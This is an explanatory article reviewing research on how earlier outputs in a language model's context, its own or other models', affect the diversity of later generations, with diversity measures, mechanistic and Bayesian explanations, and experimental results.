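# Whether showing a language model its own or other models' earlier outputs narrows the diversity of later generations

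## What is being asked, and how variety is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. It picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. People who need many answers, such as story ideas, simulated survey replies or thousands of practice problems for training another model, depend on that variation. Often they also show the model something that a model wrote earlier, such as the previous turns of a chat or a few sample answers. Experiments have found that in some settings this makes the new answers more similar to the earlier ones, and in others less similar. The effect may also depend on whether the earlier text came from the same model or from another.

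### How earlier output reaches a model

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The program randomly draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. T is the temperature. At T = 1, the program draws from the probabilities the model learned in training. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and as T approaches 0 the model returns nearly the same answer every time. Many experiments also use top-p sampling, which limits each draw to the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, often 0.9.

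The scores depend only on the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the context, and the words of the answer so far. The context is the text a model receives before it writes, including instructions, chat history and documents. Nothing carries over from one request to the next unless software copies it into the new context. Old outputs can also reach a new model as training data, a separate route that can end in model collapse, which is a loss of variety and accuracy over successive generations of models.

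An earlier output commonly gets into the context in one of four ways. When a user asks a chatbot for a tree, reads "oak" and asks again in the same conversation, the second request includes "oak" in the chat history, marked as the model's own reply. A developer may paste three old product reviews into an instruction as examples of the desired style. A search tool may add a web page as a source, and if a model wrote that page, there may be no sign of this on it. Or an editor may provide a paragraph as a draft and ask for a better version. In each case the earlier output is an anchor, a text in the context that the model can react to.

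Self-conditioning means generating with the model's own earlier outputs in the context. Peer-conditioning means generating with other models' outputs, or text presented as theirs, in the context. Because text can be labeled with the wrong author, separating the effect of the true author from the effect of the label requires experiments designed for that purpose. The baseline for both is independent sampling, which means asking the same question many times with no earlier answers in the context.

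Variety can also be measured within a run, meaning a chain of generations that share a history, or between runs. For example, a hundred people might each open a chat and ask for ten trees, one after another. If every chat produces the same ten trees, within-run diversity is high but between-run diversity is close to zero. If one chat gives "oak" ten times, the next gives "maple" ten times, and so on, the collection is varied even though each run repeats a single answer. Someone who reads one chat would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the model from someone who pools all hundred. Under independent sampling, each run contains only one answer, so all the variety is between runs.

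### Counting answers and measuring distance

For short answers, counting is enough. Say that ten independent requests for a tree return "oak" six times, "maple" three times and "willow" once. That makes 3 distinct answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, of which 15 agree on oak and 3 on maple, so 18 of 45 pairs agree, a share of 0.40. A third measure is entropy, which takes account of how evenly the answers spread:

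H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answer i. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, H is about 1.30 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. For these shares it is about 2.5.

| Split of ten answers | Distinct answers | Share of pairs that agree | Entropy (bits) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
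| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1.9 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 2.5 |
| all different | 10 | 0 | 3.32 | 10.0 |

The middle rows have the same number of distinct answers, although one is more lopsided. This number also increases with sample size, so comparing it is only fair between samples of equal size.

Exact matching stops working once answers run to a sentence or more, because two long texts almost never coincide. Researchers then turn to embedding similarity. An encoder, itself a trained neural network, assigns each text a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when the directions coincide and near 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. For K answers with vectors e₁, e₂ and so on, the mean pairwise similarity is

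S = [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), with the sum over all pairs i < j

If the cosine were 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, this formula would give the 0.40 from the tree example. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses 1 − S to measure diversity in meaning. It also computes the Vendi Score, which applies the entropy idea to the table of cosines to get an effective number of outputs, which ranges from 1 if all K texts are identical to K if no two are related.

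Counts and embeddings can give different results. An exact-match count treats "Time is a river that carries us all" and "Time is a river, and we only float" as two distinct answers, but both compare time to a river, and an encoder would place them close together. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar difference when they sampled sixteen stories per prompt from Olmo 3, an open model family, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In one version of the model, a score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, which means the stories used a wider range of phrases but were closer in meaning.

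Embedding similarity can also mislead. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pair of answers with an embedding similarity of 0.852 that people rated only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. Across 90 pairs of answers, embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with people's ratings of shared meaning, while a method that used the same encoder but matched the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.606. Length and formatting can also distort embedding measures. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), an embedding measure ranked Ernie 4.5 as the clearest outlier in content because of its wordiness and formatting. When answers were limited to one word, the model was in the more conformist half of those tested.

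A third option is to have a person or another model label the idea in each answer and then count the labels. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* for 750 metaphors about time from fifteen models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number of ideas was 1.86.

The choice of measure can determine what an experiment appears to find. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of directions over which the answers spread in embedding space more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change well within chance. It is therefore hard to argue that the instruction tripled the number of ideas, though the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers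 did fall, from 48% to about 35%.

### How alike independent answers already are

A model's outputs are already quite similar to one another when it sees no earlier text, and any effect of earlier text adds to that similarity. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They sent 100 of these to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, without seeing any earlier answers.

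The researchers measured similarity both within and between models. Within one model, the average similarity among the 50 answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. This is mode collapse, in which a model keeps repeating a few answers when many others would do. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When the researchers plotted 1,250 metaphors about time in two dimensions, they saw two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

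A similarity of 0.8 looks extreme next to the scores of random pairs of answers from the whole collection, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. This is partly because most of those pairs answer different requests, so they share neither topic nor format. In a later revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter comparison from the answers of 43 of the original models. They took pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To decide which ideas counted as different, they clustered the vectors in one test and had a language model read the texts in another. Pairs chosen by clustering had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. For pairs chosen by the language model, the figures were 0.70 and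 20%. A threshold of 0.8 therefore also counts as similar some answers that a reader would call different.

The objection makes the effect smaller but does not remove it. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to add variety. That is two to three times the rate among pairs with different ideas. The claim that the time metaphors fall into two groups is weaker, because rivers appear in 90.2% of the answers in Jiang and colleagues' data and weaving in only 3.3%. One idea dominates and the others are rare, which is arguably a more severe concentration than two groups would be. The rare alternatives do exist, though, and a change of prompt might bring them out.

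Neither team measured how alike people's answers would be. "Time is a river" is an old human metaphor, so a model that repeats it may only be copying its source. Parikh's census partly fills this gap by comparing models with people, and it needs no similarity threshold because it matches answers exactly. Parikh put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", to 105 models in eight fresh conversations each. Oak made up 95% of all tree answers, and when asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with published records of what people say first. The top answer made up 69% of model answers on average and 36% of human ones, and the models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. For trees, the figures were 95% and 31%. The comparison is imperfect, because the people were American undergraduates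 from around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, but the gap is still wide.

The census also gives each model a score for how far it departs from the rest. The surprisal of an answer a is

s(a) = −log₂ [(n(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

where n(a) is how often the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of their answers and V is the number of distinct answers in play. Each extra bit means an answer half as common among the others. Average scores run from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model. Departing from the rest is not the same as being varied: Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in eight conversations out of eight, where the usual answer is cheddar. It is repetitive and unusual at once.

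When models avoid the obvious answer, they often give the same alternative. Mustard makes up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. When asked for an unusual fruit, an earlier panel of 44 models answered durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%. If an earlier answer in the context only steers a model away from its most common answer, the model may well give the same replacement every time. Variety would then rise within each run but hardly at all between runs.

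Much of this sameness is in place early in a model's training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, repeated the 50-answer design on open models at successive stages of post-training. Most requests already had a mean similarity above 0.7 after the first stage, in which a model learns to follow instructions from worked examples. The preference for certain answers seems to form even earlier. When the researchers added a single metaphor comparing time to a sandwich to the training examples, the resulting model never adopted it and still used a river metaphor 48% of the time. The model adopted an implausible metaphor only when the examples included five to seven copies of it.

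Whether models are growing more alike depends on the measure. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured the embedding distance (1 minus the cosine) between answers from different providers' models. On a classic creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from the Hivemind study, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Because they collected only one answer per model for each prompt, they could not measure whether individual models also became more repetitive.

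Qiu and colleagues later revisited the trend with 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. They followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026, with at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 requests. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly. Embedding distance between models still fell by 10%, in line with Patel and colleagues' findings. But the models moved 9.6% further apart on the sentence-by-sentence measure of content, which tracked human judgment better, and the gap in vocabulary richness grew by 78%. Models did converge in some layout habits, such as the use of lists.

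So individual models have become more repetitive, but they have not become more like one another in wording and fine content. These were mostly small open models, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently. In peer-conditioning, then, an answer borrowed from another model will probably share the gist of what the recipient would have written anyway, but it can still bring in words and details that the recipient would rarely produce on its own.

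## Why earlier text can pull the next answer closer or push it away

An earlier answer in the context can affect the next one only by changing the scores of the possible next tokens. Some parts of the network raise the scores of tokens already in the context, and other parts lower them. Which effect is stronger depends on what the context looks like. Three answers in a row may resemble either examples of what the user wants, which makes a similar answer more likely, or the start of a list, which makes a different answer more likely.

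### Copying and suppression inside the network

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, move information between parts of a text through attention heads. At each step, a head gives every earlier token a weight and draws mostly on the tokens with the highest weights. Some heads, called induction heads, copy earlier text. If the context contains "my favourite tree is the oak" and the new answer has reached "my favourite tree is the", an induction head finds the earlier match and raises the score of "oak". Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a thesis on how models learn from context and from their own output, credits Elhage and colleagues with identifying induction heads.

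A small rise in a token's score can matter because probability depends exponentially on score. At temperature 1, adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 2.7, which would raise a 10% chance to 23%. Each repeat also adds another copy to the context, which can make the next repeat more likely.

Copying is only one cause of repetition. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, studied Pythia, a family of small open models without assistant training. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to 50 characters and had the models continue them, always choosing the most likely token. 82% of the continuations fell into a loop. The researchers then pasted each loop twice into a new prompt, so that the model would produce the same words for a different reason. The natural loops had a high probability from the start, while the pasted ones began with a much lower probability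 that climbed steeply with each cycle.

Two attention heads supported repetition in both settings, while others did so in only one. With the pasted loops, the model kept copying even though several heads favoured a token that would have broken the loop. More heads favoured such a token, and more strongly, as the loop repeated. Loops like these are less common in large models that sample at random, but the experiment shows that identical repetitions can have different causes, so a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

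A model that has seen three river metaphors might write a fourth in fresh wording, which copying words cannot explain. In *On the In-context Generation of Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on training data. Documents tend to stay on a few topics, so a model that predicts them well must learn to infer the current topic and continue it. They proved that, in a simplified model of text, this repetition of topics is enough to make a language model continue the same pattern. They also trained small transformers on artificial text to study how the data and the network's design affect this ability.

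When writing a list, a model must instead avoid repeating its earlier answers. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked two assistant models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At every step, the models' feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, raised the scores of all three answers, including those already given. In later layers, attention heads lowered the scores of the answers already given, and the feed-forward layers reinforced the reduction.

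The earlier answers also helped the models recall further answers of the same kind. An "oak" in the context might therefore make a second "oak" less likely but "maple" more likely. Yan and Jia analysed only lists with three correct answers, so they explain how models avoid repetition but don't measure how often models fail to avoid it. They also tracked specific answer tokens, so a model might still suppress "river" and then compare time to a stream.

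### Earlier answers as examples

A simple model from probability theory shows how strong the pull could be. In a Pólya urn, as *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) describes it, someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with an extra ball of the same colour. Suppose the urn starts with one ball for answer A and one for answer B. After t draws, of which n were A,

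P(next answer is A) = (1 + n) / (2 + t)

After one A, the probability that the next answer is also A is 2/3. After five As and no Bs, it is 6/7. A statistician who started with no idea how often A occurs and treated each earlier answer as evidence would calculate the same probabilities.

Two answers from the same run agree two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time under independent sampling. Answers from separate runs still agree half the time because the runs share no history. Over a long run, the share of A settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Across many runs, A still makes up half of all answers, so a count of the pooled answers would show no loss of variety.

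The size of the effect depends on how firm the model's preferences are at the start. With starting weights a and b, the probability of A becomes (a + n) / (a + b + t):

| Starting weights for A and B | A at first | A after one A | A after five As | Agreement within a run | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
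| 10 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The last row resembles mode collapse. If A is "oak" and B is "maple", self-conditioning adds little sameness because there was little variety to lose. But if someone puts a single "maple" in the context, the probability of "maple" rises from 10% to 18%, and two new answers that both follow it agree 70% of the time instead of 82%. A model that moves towards what it sees can therefore become more varied, provided that the added text is something it would rarely have written. With eight copies of "maple" in the context, "oak" and "maple" would be equally likely, and with more than eight, "maple" would become the more likely answer.

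A real transformer can behave like the urn. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) trained one on sequences of zeros and ones, each with its own hidden probability of a one, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. When the trained network generated sequences from an empty prompt, their shares of ones spread across the whole range from 0 to 1, as they do with the urn. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the shares closely followed the distribution given by Bayes' rule, which has a mean of 6/34, or about 18%.

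That network had learned nothing else, but *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open general-purpose language models with the urn formula. The study showed each model up to 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and recorded the probability the model gave to heads on the next flip. These probabilities usually moved in the right direction, but those from smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and those from larger models often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The smaller models' predictions could also differ depending on whether the same flips came one per chat turn or all in one prompt.

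Overshooting matters if a model is then shown its own answers. In an urn model, the shares of different answers even out if each draw adds less than proportional reinforcement, but only one answer eventually remains if each draw adds more. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) explains this for a system that recommends items to a user. If larger models react to their own answers as they did to the coin, their runs might end up repeating one answer.

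Forgetting can have the same result. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) changed a coin's bias halfway through a sequence and found that models' predictions fitted Bayes' rule best if older flips counted for less. At each step, the best-fitting rule multiplied the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor γ. After assistant training, γ fell from 0.88 to 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 0.69 to 0.91 for Mistral-7B.

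With such a discount, the total weight of past evidence levels off at 1/(1 − γ), and each new answer changes the probability p of A to

p′ = γp + (1 − γ)x, where x is 1 if the answer was A and 0 if it was B

In the ordinary urn, these steps shrink as the history grows, but here they do not, so p can settle only at 0 or 1. At γ = 0.47, a single A moves p from 50% to 77%. If a model followed this rule with its own answers, every run would eventually repeat one answer forever, half of them A and half B. This is an extrapolation from Gupta and colleagues' fit, because they supplied the flips instead of using the model's own answers.

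Ott proves a related result for a program that fits a normal distribution to some data, draws new samples from the fit, and repeats. If each round discards the old samples and draws the same number of new ones, the spread shrinks to zero. If it keeps all the samples, the expected variance levels off above zero, at about 92% of its original value with 20 samples per round.

Ott also uses "context collapse" to describe deterioration during a single long generation. The evidence is one transcript in which deepseek-r1:8b, a small reasoning model, starts sensibly on a word problem about a house renovation and ends in gibberish. This is a loss of coherence, which is different from a loss of variety, and one transcript cannot show how common it is.

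### When the history looks like a list

A model that treats its earlier answers as a list of distinct items behaves very differently from the urn. If only two answers were possible, it would always give B after A. Every run would then contain the same two items, even though the answers within a run would always differ.

The context often leaves both readings open. Let q be the weight a model gives to the list reading, with the rest going to the urn with one ball for each answer. After one A, the probability of a second is

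P(A again) = (1 − q) × 2/3

This equals 1/2, the rate under independent sampling, when q is 1/4. The earlier answer makes a repeat more likely when q is lower than that and less likely when q is higher. With the firmer starting weights of 10 and 10, a q of about 5% cancels the pull. An instruction such as "give me a different one" raises q, so it could reverse the effect of the same earlier text.

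The earlier answers also change q. Two identical answers rule out the list reading. If q starts at 1/4 and the first two answers differ, Bayes' rule raises it to 1/2, because a list always produces a different second answer and the urn does so only a third of the time. Chance differences in the first few answers could therefore lead some runs to repeat answers and others to keep producing new ones, even with the same model and prompt.

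Such a change can be sudden. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave versions of GPT-3.5 sequences of coin flips that followed a simple repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. With a short history, the models continued with random-looking flips. As the history grew, they switched sharply to repeating the pattern, which suggests that one interpretation had replaced another rather than gradually blending with it. In experiments on diversity, the effect of one earlier answer may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of ten.

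Human ideas of randomness could also push the next answer away from earlier ones. People tend to judge sequences with long streaks as less random than they are, a bias known as the gambler's fallacy. A model that imitates how people write "random" answers might therefore avoid repeats even when it isn't told to.

### A model's own answer as an action

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the foundations* that who wrote the earlier text should make a difference, though it has made none so far. Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. When the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly infer that the prize is there. If the model itself picks box 1 at random and makes the same inference, it becomes certain of a prize that it has only a 50% chance of finding.

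The mistake is to treat an action as an observation. Let θ be the hidden fact (where the prize is) and a the choice of box. The two cases call for different updates:

- someone who knew θ made the choice: P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ)
- the model made the choice without knowing θ: P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The notation do(a) marks a as an intervention, so choosing a gives no evidence about θ. A model can still learn from the consequences of its choice, such as a frog.

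Ortega and colleagues illustrated the danger with a game of five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. They simulated a player that imitated an expert but did not know which machine was best. When the player treated its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best, it settled on a bad machine in two of three runs. In one of those, it chose the same machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions instead, it explored more in all three runs and ended mostly on the best machine. These few runs only illustrate the error, which follows from the mathematics.

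When a user asks a model for a tree, the model does not know exactly what the user wants. Its own earlier answer of "oak" gives it no information about this, but "oak" from the user, or from another author who knows what the user wants, does. The user's reaction is also informative, since a second request right after "oak" may suggest that oak was not enough. Another model's answer is informative only if that model had knowledge or context that the first one lacked.

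A model is sometimes right to stay close to its own text. If it names a character Clara, that choice settles the character's name, and later paragraphs should keep it. The distinction also stops mattering when the request already makes the hidden fact clear. The risk is greatest when the request is vague, which is often when people want variety.

A basic language model receives one stream of tokens and learns to predict them all in the same way, so ordinary next-token training doesn't teach it this distinction. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model acts first and an expert then reveals what the right action would have been. This requires an expert who knows the hidden fact, and existing text cannot supply one on demand.

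### Testing whether the updating is Bayesian

If a model's own samples contain no new information, they should not change its predictions on average. This is the martingale property:

P(A | history) = average of P(A | history + new samples), over the samples the model might generate

The urn satisfies this property. Half the time the first answer is A, which raises the probability that the next answer is A to 2/3. Half the time it is B, which lowers that probability to 1/3, so the average is still 1/2. A model can therefore satisfy the property while each of its runs becomes repetitive. A systematic shift towards one answer would break the property and make separate runs more alike.

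In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested six models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they gave the models 50 coin flips and had them generate either 25 or 100 more. Over 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, the models left that range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test with patient records written in words.

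Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from context is not Bayesian, and call the shifts "introspective hallucinations". They also point out that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of drifting at each step, the chance that it drifts at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Long chains of self-conditioning are therefore more likely to drift than short ones.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) later qualified this conclusion in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They object to tests that require predictions to stay the same when the examples are reordered, and show that a model can be sensitive to order and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian one. In their experiments, transformers' predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to a simple count of past frequencies, especially when there was little data. After a single A, a simple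 count would give A a probability of 1, so the urn's 2/3 is probably the better first guess at a model's prediction.

Researchers train prior-fitted networks specifically to make Bayesian predictions. *Position* (2025) reports that the spread of their predictions shrank slightly over the first few self-generated samples and then stabilised, so self-conditioning can cause some narrowing even in these networks. For models that reason in words, *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes measuring whether a model's initial opinion predicts the direction in which its opinion later moves. A Bayesian reasoner's initial opinion would not predict that direction.

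### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms lead to different expectations for self-conditioning, peer-conditioning and instructions:

| Mechanism | Own earlier text | Another author's text | Instruction to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Closer, often in the same words | Equally close to the same words | Has to outweigh the copying |
| Inference from examples | Closer within a run, with separate runs settling on different answers | Closer to the anchor, but more varied if the anchor is rare for the model | Works against the examples |
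| Suppression in lists | Away from the items shown | Away from the items shown | Strengthens the push |
| Own output as action | No shift from the answer alone | Closer if the author knew something relevant | Followed, because the user's request is evidence |

Only the last row depends on who wrote the text. For that effect to occur, the model needs some sign of authorship, such as the markers that separate speakers in a chat or a recognisable style. If the same text has the same effect whichever author it is attributed to, copying or inference from examples is the simpler explanation. Comparing the effects of a model's own answers with those of another model's answers cannot show whether authorship matters, because the answers also differ in content.

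How well an instruction works against a repetitive history is harder to predict. Gupta and colleagues told models in words how often a coin landed heads. This had little effect on models without assistant training, which gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the stated figure. Showing them three example flips improved their predictions markedly. Assistant models did somewhat better with the verbal description, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. The instruction "Never repeat an answer" is similarly absolute, so assistant models may follow it more reliably than a request for a little more variety.

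## One answer repeated in the chat history

Suppose a user asks a chatbot the same question five times and gets an identical reply each time. Identical replies rule out the list reading, so copying and inference from examples should both make the sixth answer more like the first five. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) wrote such histories themselves to measure the strength of this effect.

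They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used Infinity Chat 100, the set of open-ended requests from the Hivemind study, and 95 prompts each from PRISM and Community Alignment, two other collections of real users' questions. Each model first answered every question 50 times independently, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The researchers picked one of the 50 answers at random and built three contexts from it. In two of them, the question and the chosen answer appeared as earlier turns of the chat, twice in one context and five times in the other. In the third, the user offered the chosen answer once, as a suggestion. The model then wrote 50 new answers in each context.

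The table gives the average number of distinct answers out of 50, counted by exact match, and the mean embedding similarity among them:

| Model and context | Distinct, Infinity Chat | Similarity, Infinity Chat | Distinct, PRISM | Similarity, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no history | 44.73 | 0.875 | 48.47 | 0.879 |
| two repeats | 42.50 | 0.873 | 46.39 | 0.887 |
| five repeats | 45.25 | 0.879 | 45.60 | 0.889 |
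| user suggestion | 45.00 | 0.867 | 46.44 | 0.918 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no history | 46.19 | 0.907 | 42.35 | 0.868 |
| two repeats | 35.92 | 0.930 | 38.97 | 0.861 |
| five repeats | 21.68 | 0.946 | 17.84 | 0.915 |
| user suggestion | 39.00 | 0.887 | 42.09 | 0.834 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no history | 47.61 | 0.839 | 49.40 | 0.845 |
| two repeats | 30.76 | 0.876 | 33.77 | 0.917 |
| five repeats | 15.05 | 0.907 | 7.92 | 0.979 |
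| user suggestion | 38.76 | 0.815 | 28.11 | 0.888 |

With one answer repeated five times in the chat history, Gemini gave about two-thirds fewer distinct answers on Infinity Chat and Claude gave less than half as many, while GPT-4.1 showed no drop. When a PRISM user's question asked whether people would buy a pill that promised a flat stomach in three days, Gemini worded every answer differently without a history. After five repeats of one answer, 44 of its 50 answers were identical.

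### Fewer wordings or fewer ideas

Repeating one answer five times in the chat history raised the embedding similarity for every model on all three sets of questions. The rise was only 0.004 for GPT-4.1 on Infinity Chat, where the independent answers were already so alike that similarity had little room to rise.

The user's suggestion had less consistent effects. On PRISM, it barely changed how many distinct answers GPT-4.1 gave, but similarity rose from 0.879 to 0.918, so the model still worded its answers differently but covered a narrower range of content. On Infinity Chat, Claude gave fewer distinct answers, but similarity fell from 0.907 to 0.887. Claude's similarity also fell on the other two sets. Perhaps some of Claude's answers copied the suggestion exactly while others commented on it, extended it or proposed an alternative. Nam and colleagues did not sort the answers by type, so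 this is a guess.

All 50 new answers also follow the same anchor, so these figures measure within-run diversity. As with the urn, variety between runs could survive even if the model copied a great deal. Suppose that two independent answers agree with probability S, and that a model copies its anchor with probability c and otherwise answers as if it had seen no history. Two answers that follow the same history then agree with probability

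c² + (1 − c²)S

If S is 0.02 and c is 0.8, two chats with the same anchor agree about 65% of the time. Two chats whose anchors the model wrote independently agree only 2% of the time, because copying a random answer doesn't change how likely each answer is. This holds only if the model copies all anchors equally readily. If it copied its typical answers more often than its unusual ones, separate chats would become more alike too.

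Nam and colleagues drew one anchor per question, so their experiment cannot show which of these happens. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) hints that histories can make chats diverge. It examined questions that came up more than once in 100 conversations with Llama 3.1. The model sometimes reacted to the same question differently depending on the conversation, more often when the conversation had stayed on one topic.

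### Sample programs

A correct sample solution can also narrow the range of later answers. Nam and colleagues took Claude Sonnet 4's solutions to five programming problems and rewrote them by hand to use a different method. One rewritten program looked up the answer in a table of all six orderings of three letters instead of checking which letters were out of place. Another used recursion, in which a function calls itself, where the original filled in an array step by step. The researchers then put the sample in the chat history, either as the models' own reply in five earlier turns or once as the user's suggestion. The models wrote 50 programs for each problem at temperature 0.2.

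The researchers counted the distinct programs and, separately, the programs that used the sample's method. These are the averages out of 50 across the five problems:

| Model | Distinct, no sample | Distinct, five turns | Distinct, user suggestion | Sample's method, no sample | Sample's method, five turns | Sample's method, user suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.6 | 27.8 | 20.4 | 0 | 10.2 | 30.0 |
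| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.2 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 0 | 42.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 40.8 | 50.0 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 12.6 |

Together, the models used the sample's method in 413 of 750 programs (55%) after a user suggestion and in 304 (41%) after five earlier turns. Without a sample, they used it in 36 (5%), all by Gemini. The paper's text gives adoption rates of 28% and 20%, but these appear to be the average counts out of 50 (27.5 and 20.3) with a percent sign added.

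The two counts can move in opposite directions. One problem asks for the largest product you can get by adding 1 to a single digit in a list, and the sample adds 1 to the smallest digit. After the user suggested this, all 50 of Gemini's programs used the idea, up from 35, but no two programs were identical. On the recursion problem, Claude switched to the sample's method all 50 times, but its number of distinct programs rose from 8 to 15. The sample for that problem, as printed in the paper's appendix, calls a function that it never defines. Claude's published answer fixes this bug, so different repairs may account for part of the added variety.

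On the digit problem, GPT-4.1 wrote only 3 distinct programs after five earlier turns, and none was labelled as using the sample's method. Unless this is a labelling error, a model can settle on an answer other than the one it was shown.

Five problems are too few to estimate rates precisely. They also do not test self-conditioning, because none of the three models wrote the samples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the samples most often and belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the original solutions, but the human edits and small number of samples make it impossible to say whether the shared family contributed.

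### Right and wrong answers

If models judged earlier answers by whether they were correct, they should be more likely to repeat a correct answer than a wrong one. Nam and colleagues tested this on seven small open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used 50 graduate-level science questions with four options each from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Every model answered each question 50 times, and the researchers computed the entropy of its choices, which can range from 0 to 2 bits.

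Averaged over the seven models, the entropy in bits was:

| Answer in the context | No history | Two repeats | Five repeats | Ten repeats | User, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Correct | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

In both rows, ten repeats reduced the effective number of options from about 1.9 to 1.1, whether the repeated answer was right or wrong. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) similarly found that in longer conversations, a model's final answer stayed about equally close to its previous reply whether the history was of high or low quality.

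The effect varied widely between models. After ten repeats of a wrong answer, Gemma 2 9B chose the same option every time, while Llama 3.1 8B's entropy fell from 1.16 bits to 0.48. After a single wrong suggestion from the user, Gemma 2 2B's entropy stayed at about 0.90 bits, but Qwen2.5 3B's fell from 0.64 to 0.03.

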